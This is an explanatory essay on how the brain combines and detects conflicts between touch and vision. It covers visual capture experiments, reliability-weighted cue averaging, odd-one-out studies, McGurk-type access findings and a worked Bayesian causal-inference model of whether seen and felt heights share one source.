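# When touch and vision disagree: how the brain detects the conflict and when it becomes conscious

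## What can happen when touch and vision disagree

Someone who picks up a cup both sees and feels its size, shape and material, and normally forms a single impression of it. But vision and touch rarely agree exactly, and a lens, a mirror or a misleading surface can make them disagree much more. Psychologists have created such conflicts since at least the 1930s to find out which sense people follow and whether they notice the mismatch.

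The American psychologist James Gibson gave an early demonstration using a wedge prism and a short metal rod. People first felt the rod with their eyes closed and correctly perceived it as straight. They then let go, opened their eyes and looked at it through the prism, which made it look curved. They did not know it was the same rod. When they touched it while still looking through the prism, it felt curved too. Scientific American's *Touching Illusions* reports that they noticed no rivalry between the senses and that the rod did not seem unstable.

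### A square that looked like a rectangle

In 1964 the psychologists Rock and Victor measured how far this goes. They fixed a 25 mm white plastic square inside a box. People looked at it through a curved, clear plastic lens that squeezed the image to about half its width, so that the square looked like an upright rectangle. While looking, they reached round the back and grasped the square through a black silk cloth, which kept them from seeing their own distorted fingers. After five seconds, some drew the shape they had perceived, some picked a match by eye from a row of rectangles, and some picked a match by touch. For comparison, other people only looked at the square or only grasped it. Each person gave a single judgement, because Rock and Victor expected the effect to fail once someone had found out about the lens.

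Locke (1977), in *Sensory Dominance an Experiment Across Cultures*, gives the average results:

| How people answered | Looked and grasped | Only looked | Only grasped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing (length divided by width) | 1.85 | 1.9 | 0.98 |
| Match by eye (width in mm) | 14.1 | 13.4 | 23.1 |
| Match by touch (width in mm) | 14.5 | 14.1 | 20.5 |

People who both saw and held the square answered almost as if they had only seen it. In each row, however, their average is shifted towards touch by about 5 to 7 per cent of the distance between the other two groups. These shifts are too small to be convincing in any single row, but all three are in the same direction. Ernst and Bülthoff, in *Merging the senses into a robust percept* (2004), describe the influence of touch in this experiment as small but consistent. We would expect this if the brain weights each sense by its reliability and vision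 is usually more reliable for size.

About one in five people noticed the conflict, and they leaned more towards touch than the others. Stokes and Biggs, in *The dominance of the visual*, explain that some of them noticed because they had looked away from the eyepiece, against instructions, and so had felt the square for a moment without seeing it. Others became suspicious of the viewing apparatus. Everyone used the same lens and square, so the size of the disagreement cannot explain who noticed it.

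It is less clear that the square *felt* narrow. People might have ignored their hand, remembered what they saw, and later felt along the row for a rectangle that fit the memory. *Touch dominates haptic estimates of discordant visual-haptic size* (Hershberger and Misceo, 1996) raises this possibility about a companion experiment, in which a lens shrank the whole square. People who only looked judged its sides to be 15.8 mm long, and people who also held it chose a match by touch that averaged 16.2 mm. Those who held it could have been matching either how the square felt or how they remembered it looking.

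Rock and Victor also asked some people to keep hold of the shrunken square while closing and opening their eyes. Of 38 people, 23 said that it felt larger with their eyes closed, and the rest reported no definite impression. As Hershberger and Misceo point out, these people were no longer naive by then, so the result is weaker than it looks. Still, the participants presumably did not believe that a piece of plastic was growing and shrinking in their fingers, so it is hard to attribute the change they felt to memory or guesswork.

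### Visual capture and its limits

Psychologists call this kind of result visual capture, meaning that what a person perceives follows vision almost entirely even though another sense indicates something else. The name goes back to the French researcher Tastevin, who in 1937 hid people's fingers under a cloth and showed them a plaster finger sticking out several centimetres away. They took the plaster finger for their own and located their sensations of touch in it. In 1967 Rock and Charles Harris went much further, claiming in the summary line of their *Scientific American* article, "Vision and Touch", that vision completely dominates touch and even shapes it.

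That claim is too strong for size. Hershberger and Misceo had students hold plastic squares while looking at them through a lens that halved their visible size. The squares averaged 50 mm by touch and 25 mm by sight. Unlike Rock and Victor's participants, the students knew that the task was about size, and they judged squares repeatedly. In the second experiment, eight of them learned only after letting go of each square whether they would match it by eye or by touch. Their visual matches averaged 34.6 mm and their touch matches 43.2 mm. Both senses influenced the matches, but the sense used for matching had more influence. Hershberger and Misceo conclude that neither sense inherently dominates the perception of size. They add that such a square should have appeared discordant to the students, but they infer this from the size estimates, not from students' reports of a conflict.

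Visual capture of shape seems harder to overcome. Stokes and Biggs cite experiments by Power and Graham in which it persisted even when people were told to feel the object very thoroughly, and occurred even in expert potters. In later work, Power stretched the visible square until two of its sides looked 80 per cent longer than the others, and people's judgements still followed vision. For texture, however, people may follow touch more closely than sight. How far vision dominates therefore depends on the property, how clear each sense is and what people are trying to do.

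### Which kind of touch

The word "touch" also covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates touch that works entirely through the skin from haptic touch, which involves movement and usually draws on proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they move. Proprioception is at work even when the hand touches nothing of interest. Haptics is the perception of an object by actively feeling it, and it relies on receptors in the skin, muscles, tendons and joints, which *Haptic perception* (Lederman and Klatzky, 2009) reviews together.

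Rock and Victor made no such distinctions and used "touch" for any experience from mechanical contact with objects. Their participants grasped a square, so the experiment was mainly about haptics, as was Gibson's. In *Visual capture produced by prism spectacles* (1965), Hay, Pick and Ikeda tested proprioception instead. Eighteen students looked at their own motionless right hand through a prism that displaced it by 14 degrees. They pressed a button under a shelf with their unseen left hand to mark where the right index finger felt to be in some trials and where it looked to be in others. With their eyes covered, they marked the finger's position almost perfectly. Seeing the hand through the prism shifted its felt position by 8.6 degrees, while the presence of the hand shifted its seen position by only 0.7 degrees, which is within measurement error.

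In that experiment, Hay and his co-authors told the students that they might feel their hand in one place and see it in another, and asked them to judge each position separately. Most of the students still commented that they were unaware of any discrepancy.

Experiments on the skin alone give somewhat different results. *The influence of vision on tactile stroke perception*, a conference abstract, describes a mirror-box study in which participants felt strokes on a hidden hand while watching another hand being stroked in a different direction. They frequently felt the touch in the direction they saw. When the two directions were exactly opposite, people reported either the real direction or the seen one, and nothing in between. There is no obvious halfway point between a stroke towards the fingers and a stroke towards the wrist, whereas a square can easily feel a few millimetres narrower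 than it is. A finding about one kind of touch may therefore not apply to another.

Much of the evidence on conflicts between the senses comes from sight and sound. In the ventriloquist effect, people hear a voice as coming from where they see matching movement, such as a dummy's mouth. Scientific American notes that they locate the voice correctly with their eyes closed. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes which speech sound people hear. A recorded "ba" sounds like "va" when it is played with a video of someone saying "va", and people continue to hear "va" after they learn that the recorded sound is "ba".

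### From a discrepancy to a deliberate check

These experiments mix up several things that are easier to separate in an ordinary case. Suppose a café serves coffee in a glossy plastic cup that looks like china but feels like plastic.

The result is a *discrepancy*, a difference between what two senses indicate about one property, in this case the cup's material. It exists as soon as the customer sees and holds the cup, even if nothing in the customer's brain registers it. The visual system might represent the cup as china and the haptic system might represent it as plastic without any process comparing the two. This may have happened in Rock and Victor's participants, if they did simply disregard what their hands felt.

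A *conflict signal* is brain activity that varies with a discrepancy and can influence later processing, whether or not the person is aware of it. For example, some activity in the customer's brain might increase with the mismatch between china and plastic and make the next lift of the cup a little more cautious, even though the customer would report nothing odd about the cup if asked. The experiments above recorded drawings, matches, button presses and comments, so they cannot show whether such signals were present. When a person feels a curved rod, their brain may not have registered the mismatch, or it may have registered it and resolved it in favour of vision, and these measures cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

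The third notion is the *noticed conflict*, a discrepancy that the person can report. The customer thinks "that's odd, it feels like plastic", and may leave it there. Ludden, Schifferstein and Hekkert, in *Beyond Surprise*, studied people's reactions to products that looked alike but felt different from one another. Surprise often gave way to interest or amusement, and sometimes to confusion or irritation. None of these requires anybody to work out what the object is made of. (In such cases the look of the product first sets up an expectation, which the hand then contradicts. Rock and Victor's participants saw and felt the square at the same moment, and that may be one reason why so few of them were surprised.)

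*Deliberate evaluation* is reasoning or checking to find out which sense is right. The customer taps the rim with a spoon, turns the cup over, or reflects that china of that thickness would weigh more. In a 1983 study by Heller, which Stokes and Biggs describe, people came close to this. Participants felt a clear acrylic shape while looking through stained glass at a different, coloured shape inside it, which appeared blurred. Eleven of the twelve chose a match for the shape they had felt. Many complained that they could not see properly, and some asked whether they should choose what they saw or what they touched, so they must have noticed that the two differed.

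Each of the four can occur without the next, but they do not form a strict sequence. If a waiter mentions that the cups are plastic, the customer knows of the discrepancy whether or not a conflict signal has occurred. The same may be true of some of Rock and Victor's participants, who learned of the conflict by looking away or by mistrusting the equipment. Finding both a conflict signal in the brain and a noticed conflict in the same person therefore does not establish that the signal led to the noticing. The *hand-off* is the step from a conflict signal to a noticed conflict, together with the further step to deliberate evaluation.

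### Access to the conflict and the feel of the object

Noticing a conflict means having conscious access to the discrepancy itself, so that information about it is available for report, reasoning and the voluntary control of action. Access to the object is not enough. Most of the people in Rock and Victor's experiment had excellent access to a rectangle, which they could draw or match, but no access to the fact that vision and touch gave different information about its shape.

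Felt experience, which is what it is like for a person to see the rod or hold the square, differs from both judgement and access. Stokes and Biggs separate experience from judgement with the example of an exhausted person who seems to see a ghost but concludes that there is none. The McGurk effect also separates experience from access. After learning about the recording, a listener can report the discrepancy and reason about it, but still hears "va".

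In the opposite case, an experience would feel wrong but the person could not tell what the conflict was. Hay and his co-authors may have observed something like this. When their students found anything strange about the hand, it was usually the hand's shape or distance rather than its direction, which the prism had shifted. But wedge prisms also distort shapes, as Gibson's rod shows, so the students may only have been describing what they saw.

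Researchers study both access and experience mainly through what people say and do. Stokes and Biggs assume that people's reports about their experience are typically reliable, but they allow that a sceptic could restate their claims as claims about judgements. Theorists of consciousness disagree about whether people can have felt experience without any access. That dispute doesn't affect whether a conflict counts as noticed, because a noticed conflict is defined only by what a person can report.

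Two questions remain. The first is what moves a discrepancy from one stage to the next. This includes why most people form a single percept and notice nothing wrong while others look again, and why only some of those who notice the mismatch start to check their senses. The second is whether neural-network theories of perception, which are based on networks of simple connected units whose connections are usually learned, account for this progression. Such a theory might explain how a seen width and a felt width become one width without explaining how a person comes to doubt the result.

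## How touch and vision are combined, and whether the separate signals survive

An older explanation, which Ernst and Bülthoff credit to the psychologists Welch and Warren, was that when the eyes and the hand disagree, the brain goes with the more precise or more appropriate sense. That would usually be vision for size and position, and hearing for timing. But how precise a sense is depends on the conditions. Dim light, for instance, makes it hard to judge size by eye but no harder to judge it by hand.

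Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Integration of simultaneous visual and haptic information*, proposed that the brain averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more reliable one so that the result is as precise as possible. Vision dominates when it is much more reliable than touch, and touch should dominate when the opposite is true.

### Averaging by reliability

Sensory estimates are noisy. If the brain estimated the height of the same bar ten times by eye, the ten answers would all differ slightly. The variance of the answers, written $\sigma^2$, measures how widely they scatter, and the reliability of the estimate is $1/\sigma^2$. Let $S_V$ be the height that vision gives on some occasion and $S_H$ the height that haptics gives. The combined estimate is

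$$\hat S = w_V S_V + w_H S_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}, \qquad w_H = 1 - w_V$$

Each weight is simply that sense's share of the total reliability. The variance of the combined estimate is

$$\sigma_{VH}^2 = \frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_H^2}$$

which is always smaller than the variance of either sense alone. If the senses are equally reliable, the variance halves and the standard deviation falls by about 29 per cent. If one sense is much worse than the other, it adds little.

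An average of the touch and vision estimates, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate if the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, neither sense is systematically wrong, and both are measuring the same thing. A large disagreement between the senses is evidence that at least one is systematically wrong or that they are measuring different things.

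To test the rule, Ernst and Banks simulated a bar whose seen and felt heights they could set separately. People wearing stereo glasses saw random dots that formed a horizontal bar standing out 3 cm from a background. A mirror hid their right hand. Two motorised devices, attached to the index finger and thumb, pushed back when the person gripped the simulated bar. "Height" here means the vertical distance between finger and thumb, which averaged 55 mm.

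Four people first used either sight or touch alone to judge which of two bars was taller. The bars were presented in succession for one second each, and one was always 55 mm tall. The experimenters defined the threshold as the extra height at which people called the other bar taller 84 per cent of the time. It was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height for touch and 4 per cent for vision without added noise. The experimenters then made the picture noisier by shifting its dots randomly nearer or farther, over a range of 67, 133 or 200 per cent of the 3 cm step. At the highest noise level, the visual threshold rose to about 20 per cent.

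The same people then compared pairs of bars using both senses. One bar in each pair had seen and felt heights that differed by up to 6 mm, and the other had the same height for both. The experimenters worked out which consistent bar seemed as tall as the conflicting one. Its height would equal the seen height if people relied only on vision, equal the felt height if they relied only on touch, and fall in between if they used both, with its position showing how much weight each sense had.

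With the clean picture, the matches were close to the seen height, much as in visual capture. With the noisiest picture, they were closer to the felt height. The formula predicts, from the thresholds for each sense alone, that the weight of vision falls from about 0.82 to about 0.15, and the measured weights were close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the brain must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar lasted.

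The weights alone do not show that people averaged the two signals because, as Ernst and Bülthoff point out, someone who used only vision on 82 per cent of trials and only touch on the rest would produce the same matches on average. People's thresholds are better evidence for fusion. With both senses, they were close to the lower values that the formula predicts, whereas switching between the senses cannot make a person more precise than the better sense alone.

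The brain might weight touch and vision by their reliability without calculating a reliability or a weight. One group of nerve cells might respond to seen heights and another to felt heights, with each cell preferring a particular height. A clear image would produce a sharp peak of activity in the visual group, and a noisy one would produce a broad hump. If the brain multiplied the visual and touch patterns together, height by height, the product would peak nearer to the peak of the sharper pattern, so the weighting would follow from the shapes of the patterns.

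Later experiments have mostly supported the rule. Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, review many in which the weights followed reliability and precision improved as predicted, as long as the conflicts were small. But Wichmann and three co-authors (2005), in *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination*, found that people judging a surface's slant weighted sight and touch by reliability but did not combine them in the statistically optimal way. *Perceiving depth from texture and disparity cues* (2023), which concerns two visual cues, challenges the assumption that the brain has access to the reliability of each cue at all. The rule is therefore best read as a good approximation to what people do in favourable conditions. It is much better established that both senses can shape a single judgement than that they always do so optimally.

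### What the average leaves out

The weights that the rule applies in a conflict can be calculated from the thresholds for the clean picture. The threshold for vision is 4 per cent of 55 mm, or 2.2 mm, and the threshold for touch is 8.5 per cent, or about 4.7 mm. Each threshold comes from comparing two bars, and both estimates are noisy, so dividing it by the square root of 2 gives the standard deviation of a single estimate. This is about 1.56 mm for vision and 3.31 mm for touch, which gives vision a weight of about 0.82 and touch a weight of about 0.18.

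If a bar looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall, the combined height is about 56.9 mm. Its standard deviation is 1.41 mm, slightly better than vision alone. The same calculation works for any pair of heights:

| Seen height (mm) | Felt height (mm) | Combined height (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 55.0 | 1.41 |
| 58 | 52 | 56.9 | 1.41 |
| 70 | 40 | 64.6 | 1.41 |

In the last row, the bar looks 70 mm tall and feels 40 mm tall, so its true height is almost certainly not within a millimetre or two of the combined estimate, 64.6 mm. Either one of the senses is badly wrong or the person is looking at one thing and holding another. But the formula for the combined variance uses only the variances of the two senses, not the heights, so it gives the same precision however far apart the heights are. The combined height doesn't reveal the problem either, because a bar that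 both looked and felt 64.6 mm tall would produce the same number.

The information needed to spot the problem is available before the two estimates are averaged. With these standard deviations, the difference between the seen and felt heights of an ordinary bar has a standard deviation of about 3.65 mm. Noise alone would produce a gap of 6 mm or more about one time in ten, but a gap of 30 mm, more than eight standard deviations, would practically never arise by chance. A brain that subtracted one estimate from the other, as well as averaging them, could easily tell a 30 mm conflict from noise.

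Multiplying the two patterns of activity would also give the brain a measure of conflict, if it kept the overall size of the product. The farther apart the two peaks are, the less the patterns overlap and the smaller the product. In Bayes' rule, the general formula for updating beliefs on evidence, this size appears only as a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Landy and colleagues note that the constant can generally be ignored when the aim is to estimate something. But it is what matters for deciding whether the two estimates belong together.

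A systematic error in one sense also can't be detected from the average alone. Landy and colleagues imagine someone whose new spectacles make an upright surface look tilted by 20 degrees, although it still feels upright. If the two senses are equally reliable, the surface seems tilted by 10 degrees when the person both sees and touches it. Combining vision with the correct signal from touch has halved the error.

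People do not seem to follow the rule when the gap is large. *The combination of vision and touch depends on spatial proximity* (Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which judgements of size became less precise as the seen and felt sizes moved apart. The formula predicts no such change. The finding suggests that something in the brain responds to the gap and weakens the fusion. However, people who sometimes followed their eyes and sometimes their hand would also give more scattered answers as the gap grew, even if nothing in their brains compared the two.

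The original bar experiment cannot settle this, because its discrepancies never exceeded 11 per cent. Its four participants said afterwards that they had not noticed any conflict. The experimenters expected that the brain might discount one of the senses if the differences were larger, but left open whether it does so when people become aware of the conflict.

When touch and vision disagree, it is hard to tell which signal to discount. Statisticians often reduce the influence of a measurement that lies far from all the others, but with only two measurements, there is no majority to show which one is the outlier.

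### Finding the odd one out

To detect a conflict, the brain has to compare the seen height with the felt height. It can only do this if it still has both estimates, or at least some trace of the difference between them, after averaging them. The average might replace the two estimates or exist alongside them.

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, tested whether the separate signals survive being combined. People saw and felt three bars, one after another. Two were identical, 55 mm tall to both the eye and the hand. The third differed in its seen height, its felt height or both, and people had to pick the odd one out without having to say how it differed. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

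The key was to change the odd bar's visual and felt heights in opposite directions. With the weights from the worked example, a bar that looks 57 mm tall and feels 46 mm tall has a weighted average of 55 mm, the same as the standard bars. If a person could perceive only the fused height, they could not tell this bar from the others, although the hand alone would usually detect a difference of 9 mm. Researchers call stimuli that differ physically but appear identical *metamers*. Complete fusion would create an unlimited number of them, including a bar that looked 60 mm tall and felt 32 mm tall.

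Someone who kept the two senses entirely separate would do better with such bars, because either height could identify the odd one, but would gain nothing from fusion when both heights changed in the same direction. Errors across many combinations of heights therefore show how far people fuse the senses and what they lose by it. *Newly learned shape–color associations show signatures of reliability-weighted averaging without forced fusion* (2022) states the test in general terms: an observer who cannot help fusing does worse with two conflicting cues than with one cue alone.

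Hillis and colleagues ran the same test within vision, using the slant of a surface. One cue was the texture gradient, the way marks on a slanted surface look smaller and more squashed towards its far end. The other was binocular disparity, the small difference between the images in the two eyes. A surface's texture could indicate more slant than the standard while its disparity indicated less.

When both cues changed in the same direction, people found the odd surface or bar better than single cues would allow, so they combined information in both versions of the task. When the cues changed in opposite directions, people using texture and disparity missed odd surfaces that they could have found with one of the cues alone. This loss was much smaller with vision and touch. Hillis and colleagues concluded that fusion within vision destroys information about the single cues, but fusion between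 vision and touch does not.

A likely reason is that, outside the laboratory, fusing touch with vision would cause errors more often than fusing two visual cues. Hospedales and Vijayakumar (2009), in *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, observe that two visual cues at the same point in the image nearly always come from the same object. Discarding their separate values would therefore rarely cause errors. But people often look at one object while handling another, for example when they read while holding a cup. If the brain irreversibly fused the seen and felt sizes, the resulting size would match neither object.

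If vision fused two cues completely, people would miss the odd surface however far apart the cues moved, as long as they cancelled out. When Hospedales and Vijayakumar re-examined the data, they found that people missed it only over a limited range and detected it once the conflict was large enough, so the separate visual signals are evidently not permanently lost.

People did lose some information when they combined vision and touch. Ernst and Banks report that, in an odd-one-out task with seen and felt bars, people had the most difficulty when the weighted average of the two signals matched the standard. In some conditions they would have done better using vision or touch alone. This effect disappeared when the conflict became large. Together, the results show that fusion is stronger within vision than between vision and touch, and that it weakens in both cases as the conflict grows. Hospedales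 and Vijayakumar reach a similar conclusion.

People could have found the odd bar in two ways when its average height did not distinguish it from the others. They could have attended to the hand alone and ignored what they saw, which would show that the felt height had survived but would not involve comparing the senses. They could also have picked the bar whose seen and felt heights differed, since the two always matched in the standard bars. Hospedales and Vijayakumar quote a remark by Hillis and colleagues that people sometimes used a difference in size, but "frequently they noticed the conflict" between the seen and felt sizes and used that.

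In the earlier task, by contrast, nobody noticed a conflict, although the equipment and the average height of the bars were much the same. The odd-one-out task included larger conflicts, and noticing them helped people pick the odd one out, whereas it would not have helped them judge which bar was taller. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

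### Separating the seen and felt object

If fusion depends on whether the touch and vision signals come from the same object, moving the seen object away from the felt one should weaken it. Gepshtein and colleagues tested this with simulated pairs of parallel surfaces. People judged the distance between the surfaces by looking, by holding them between finger and thumb, or by doing both.

Fusion helps most when the two senses are equally precise, so the experimenters began by matching them. Turning the surfaces away from the line of sight made visual judgements worse but did not affect haptic ones. The experimenters found the orientation at which each of the six observers was about equally precise with either sense. At that orientation, using both senses should improve precision by about 29 per cent, the largest gain the formula allows.

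They then separated the seen and felt surfaces sideways by 0, 30, 60 or 90 mm. When the surfaces were in the same place, observers were about as precise as the formula predicts. The benefit of using both senses shrank as the separation increased, and beyond about 30 mm observers were no more precise with two senses than with one. A control experiment ruled out the explanation that vision and touch were worse at the sides of the workspace.

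The observers had been told that what they saw and felt always belonged to the same object, and two of them were authors who knew the purpose of the experiment, but this did not restore the benefit of combining the two senses. The seen and felt sizes were always equal, so a discrepancy in position alone was enough to remove the benefit. This suggests that what people know about an object has limited influence on whether the brain fuses what they see and feel.

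Something similar may happen with real liquids. In *Both optical and rheological properties contribute to viscosity judgements* (2025), people compared how thick liquids were. Seeing and feeling the liquids together did not always improve performance, possibly because the picture was on a screen while the person stirred the liquid in a jar.

The decline over distance could be gradual even if fusion is all-or-nothing. Gepshtein and colleagues think it more likely that, at intermediate distances, the brain combined the signals on some trials and kept them apart on others, which would look gradual on average. They also consider that it may be harder to pay attention to two places than to one. This need not be a rival explanation, because paying attention to both signals may be part of how the brain combines them.

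A deeper limitation, which also applies to the bar experiment, is that more precise answers do not prove that people perceived a single, fused size. They might have perceived one size by sight and another by touch, and weighed the two only when choosing an answer. Gepshtein and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities.

*V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (2021) argues that combining vision and touch affects how people interpret what they see, not the visual experience itself. As evidence, it cites Hillis and colleagues' finding that opposite changes in vision and touch do not cancel out, as the paper argues they should if the two senses merged in perception.

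That argument assumes that a fused percept must replace the separate signals. If the brain can also keep those signals, people could perceive a fused height and still detect the odd bar by other means. The partial losses that Ernst and Banks found also count against the argument, because people who merely interpreted two intact experiences should have been able to ignore either vision or touch when doing so would have helped. At most, the odd-one-out results show that fusion between vision and touch is not compulsory at every size of conflict.

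### Hearing a combination and knowing about its parts

Speech research provides evidence that a combined percept can exist alongside information about its parts. In *Conscious access to the unisensory components of a cross-modal illusion*, Soto-Faraco and Alsius (2007) used a variant of the McGurk effect, dubbing the sound "da" onto a video of lips saying "ba". People who watch this often hear "bda", as in "abduction", but hardly ever "dba", probably because the closed lips do not fit a syllable that starts with "d".

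The researchers then shifted the sound by varying amounts, from 640 milliseconds early to 720 milliseconds late. People reported which syllable they heard and whether the sound or the video came first. If only the combined percept were accessible, the two answers should agree, so anyone who heard the seen "b" before the heard "d" should also think that the video came first.

In the first experiment, 18 people answered the two questions in separate blocks. They might have listened differently in each block, so another 21 people answered both questions about every clip. When the sound led by 160 or 240 milliseconds, the second group correctly said that it came first on 79 per cent of trials. On those correct trials, they heard "bda" 30 per cent of the time and "ba" 29 per cent. So a person could hear "b" before "d" in a clip and still correctly report that, in the same clip, the sound carrying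 the "d" came before the lip movement for "b".

A third experiment, with 10 people, used the more familiar version of the illusion, in which people hear "da" when the sound "ba" is paired with lips saying "ga". When one led the other by around 160 milliseconds, people again reported the illusion on about a third of trials while mostly judging the order correctly.

Soto-Faraco and Alsius conclude that the brain can have simultaneous access to the separate sensory events and to the result of combining them. Their evidence is convincing for timing, but it is less clear that participants had access to *what* each sense had contributed. Participants knew that the sound came first, but nobody asked them whether the sound on its own was "da" or "bda", and a person can judge which of two events came first without identifying either. The "ba" responses are also weaker evidence than the "bda" responses,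 since a single consonant has no order to reverse. For a bar that is both seen and felt, the equivalent would be knowing that the two senses disagreed without being able to say how tall the bar looked or how tall it felt.

### Using information and being conscious of it

In all these tasks people used information from the separate senses to choose a bar. Although they chose deliberately, they may not have been conscious of the information that guided the choice, and it may not have been available for anything else. Somebody who picks the third bar because it "seemed different" is aware of a difference, but perhaps not that sight and touch disagreed.

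In Ernst and Banks's bar experiment, the seen height, the felt height and the noisiness of the picture all influenced people's answers, yet none of the four participants reported noticing a conflict. The experimenters asked only at the end, so participants could have forgotten a fleeting impression that one of several hundred bars felt slightly off. Still, they did not need a lasting awareness of the conflict to combine the two heights.

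Theories of fusion cannot fill this gap, because they describe the brain's estimates but not which of them a person experiences. The philosopher Mandrigin argues in *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism* that conscious experience need not be multisensory, even if the brain combines vision and touch just as the model describes. Likewise, separate estimates could survive somewhere in the brain without people experiencing a seen height and a felt height side by side.

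In the odd-one-out task, people's comments show that they were often conscious of the conflict. Hillis and colleagues did not ask on every trial whether the seen and felt sizes agreed, so the comments cannot show how often people relied on the conflict to answer. Some correct answers may have come from noticing it, some from attending to one sense, and some from a comparison the person could not report.

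Hospedales and Vijayakumar predicted what should happen if experimenters did ask. Their model uses causal inference to estimate whether the two heights of the odd bar have the same source. If the odd bar is taller than the others to both the eye and the hand, so that its two heights match, but the person reports a mismatch, the mismatch must have come from sensory noise. That noise could just as easily have affected one of the standard bars. The model therefore predicts that people will be bad at picking the odd bar on such trials, even though they would normally find it easily.

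The same procedure could test more directly whether people can use a conflict between the senses without being aware of it. Experimenters could choose odd bars whose seen and felt heights differ from the standard in opposite directions, each by too little for one sense to detect. If people picked these bars more often than chance on trials where they said that sight and touch agreed, their choices would have to depend on a comparison between the senses that they could not report.

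## Deciding whether touch and vision report one object or two

Averaging visual and tactile estimates helps only when the eye and the hand are measuring the same thing, so the brain must judge whether the two estimates have a common source. It has to base this judgment on the noisy estimates and on past experience of how often seen and felt things belong together.

*Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Körding, Beierholm and colleagues, 2007) set out Bayesian causal inference, which has become the standard model of this judgement. They wrote it for the positions of flashes and sounds, but the same equations work for the seen and felt height of a bar.

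### Two explanations for the same measurements

The model separates the true height of a bar, $s$, from the noisy visual and haptic measurements of it, $x_V$ and $x_H$ (written $S_V$ and $S_H$ in the averaging formula). The number of sources is $C$. If $C=1$, a single height $s$ produced both measurements, and they differ only because of sensory noise, which has a standard deviation of $\sigma_V$ for vision and $\sigma_H$ for haptics. If $C=2$, the eye measured one height, $s_V$, and the hand measured another, $s_H$, and the two heights are independent.

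The model also includes two prior expectations. The size prior is a bell curve with mean $\mu_P$ and standard deviation $\sigma_P$ that describes which heights are common. The causal prior, $p_{\text{common}}$, is the probability, before any measurement, that touch and vision have a single source.

The next step is to work out how probable the two measurements are under each hypothesis. These probabilities are the likelihoods:

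$$p(x_V,x_H\mid C=1)=\int p(x_V\mid s)\,p(x_H\mid s)\,p(s)\,ds$$

$$p(x_V,x_H\mid C=2)=\int p(x_V\mid s_V)\,p(s_V)\,ds_V\int p(x_H\mid s_H)\,p(s_H)\,ds_H$$

The first integral runs over every possible height and adds up the chance that a bar of that height occurs and produces both measurements. The second line does this separately for each sense and multiplies the results. Since all the distributions are bell curves, the integrals have exact solutions. Writing $D=\sigma_V^2\sigma_H^2+\sigma_V^2\sigma_P^2+\sigma_H^2\sigma_P^2$, they are

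$$p(x_V,x_H\mid C=1)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{D}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x_V-x_H)^2\sigma_P^2+(x_V-\mu_P)^2\sigma_H^2+(x_H-\mu_P)^2\sigma_V^2}{2D}\right]$$

$$p(x_V,x_H\mid C=2)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_P^2)}}\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x_V-\mu_P)^2}{2(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_P^2)}-\frac{(x_H-\mu_P)^2}{2(\sigma_H^2+\sigma_P^2)}\right]$$

The difference between the measurements, $x_V-x_H$, appears only in the first solution. A large difference makes the measurements improbable if they have one source. If they have two sources, their probability depends only on how unusual each height is on its own.

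Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability of one source, meaning its probability once both measurements are in:

$$p(C=1\mid x_V,x_H)=\frac{p(x_V,x_H\mid C=1)\,p_{\text{common}}}{p(x_V,x_H\mid C=1)\,p_{\text{common}}+p(x_V,x_H\mid C=2)\,(1-p_{\text{common}})}$$

The observer still has to estimate the heights. Körding and colleagues assume that the aim is to keep the average squared error as small as possible, and the best estimates are then mixtures of what the observer would conclude under each hypothesis. Writing $p_1$ for the posterior probability of one source,

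$$\hat S_V=p_1\,\hat S_{C=1}+(1-p_1)\,\hat S_{V,C=2},\qquad \hat S_H=p_1\,\hat S_{C=1}+(1-p_1)\,\hat S_{H,C=2}$$

Here $\hat S_{C=1}$ is the reliability-weighted average of both measurements and the mean of the size prior. The estimates $\hat S_{V,C=2}$ and $\hat S_{H,C=2}$ each combine the measurement from one sense with the size prior.

### A worked example

The standard deviations for the simulated bars were about 1.56 mm for vision and 3.31 mm for haptics. Suppose that heights centre on 55 mm with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and that the causal prior is 0.8. These two priors are only illustrative, since nobody measured them for this task. If the measurements lie symmetrically around 55 mm, the model gives:

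| Discrepancy (mm) | Seen and felt measurements (mm) | Probability of one source | Estimated seen height (mm) | Estimated felt height (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 and 55 | 0.92 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 58 and 52 | 0.76 | 57.1 | 55.8 |
| 15 | 62.5 and 47.5 | 0.004 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

Perfect agreement doesn't make one source certain, because two unrelated bars can happen to be the same height. Matching measurements are 2.9 times as probable with one source as with two, and combining this with the prior odds of four to one gives odds of about 11.5 to one for a single source. When the measurements differ by 6 mm, they are slightly more probable with two sources, but the prior keeps the probability of one source at 0.76. That probability falls below one half at a difference of about 8.3 mm. At 15 mm, the measurements are about a thousand times as probable with two sources as with one.

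In the middle row, the model pulls the two heights to within 1.3 mm of each other but doesn't merge them, so a person's answer would depend on whether they were asked how tall the bar looked or how tall it felt. The averaging rule would instead give a single height of 56.9 mm.

A given discrepancy is also weaker evidence of two objects when vision is less reliable. With the noisiest picture that Ernst and Banks used, the standard deviation for vision was about 7.8 mm. With this value in the formulas, the probability of one source at a 15 mm discrepancy rises from 0.004 to 0.63, because errors that large are more likely when vision is poor.

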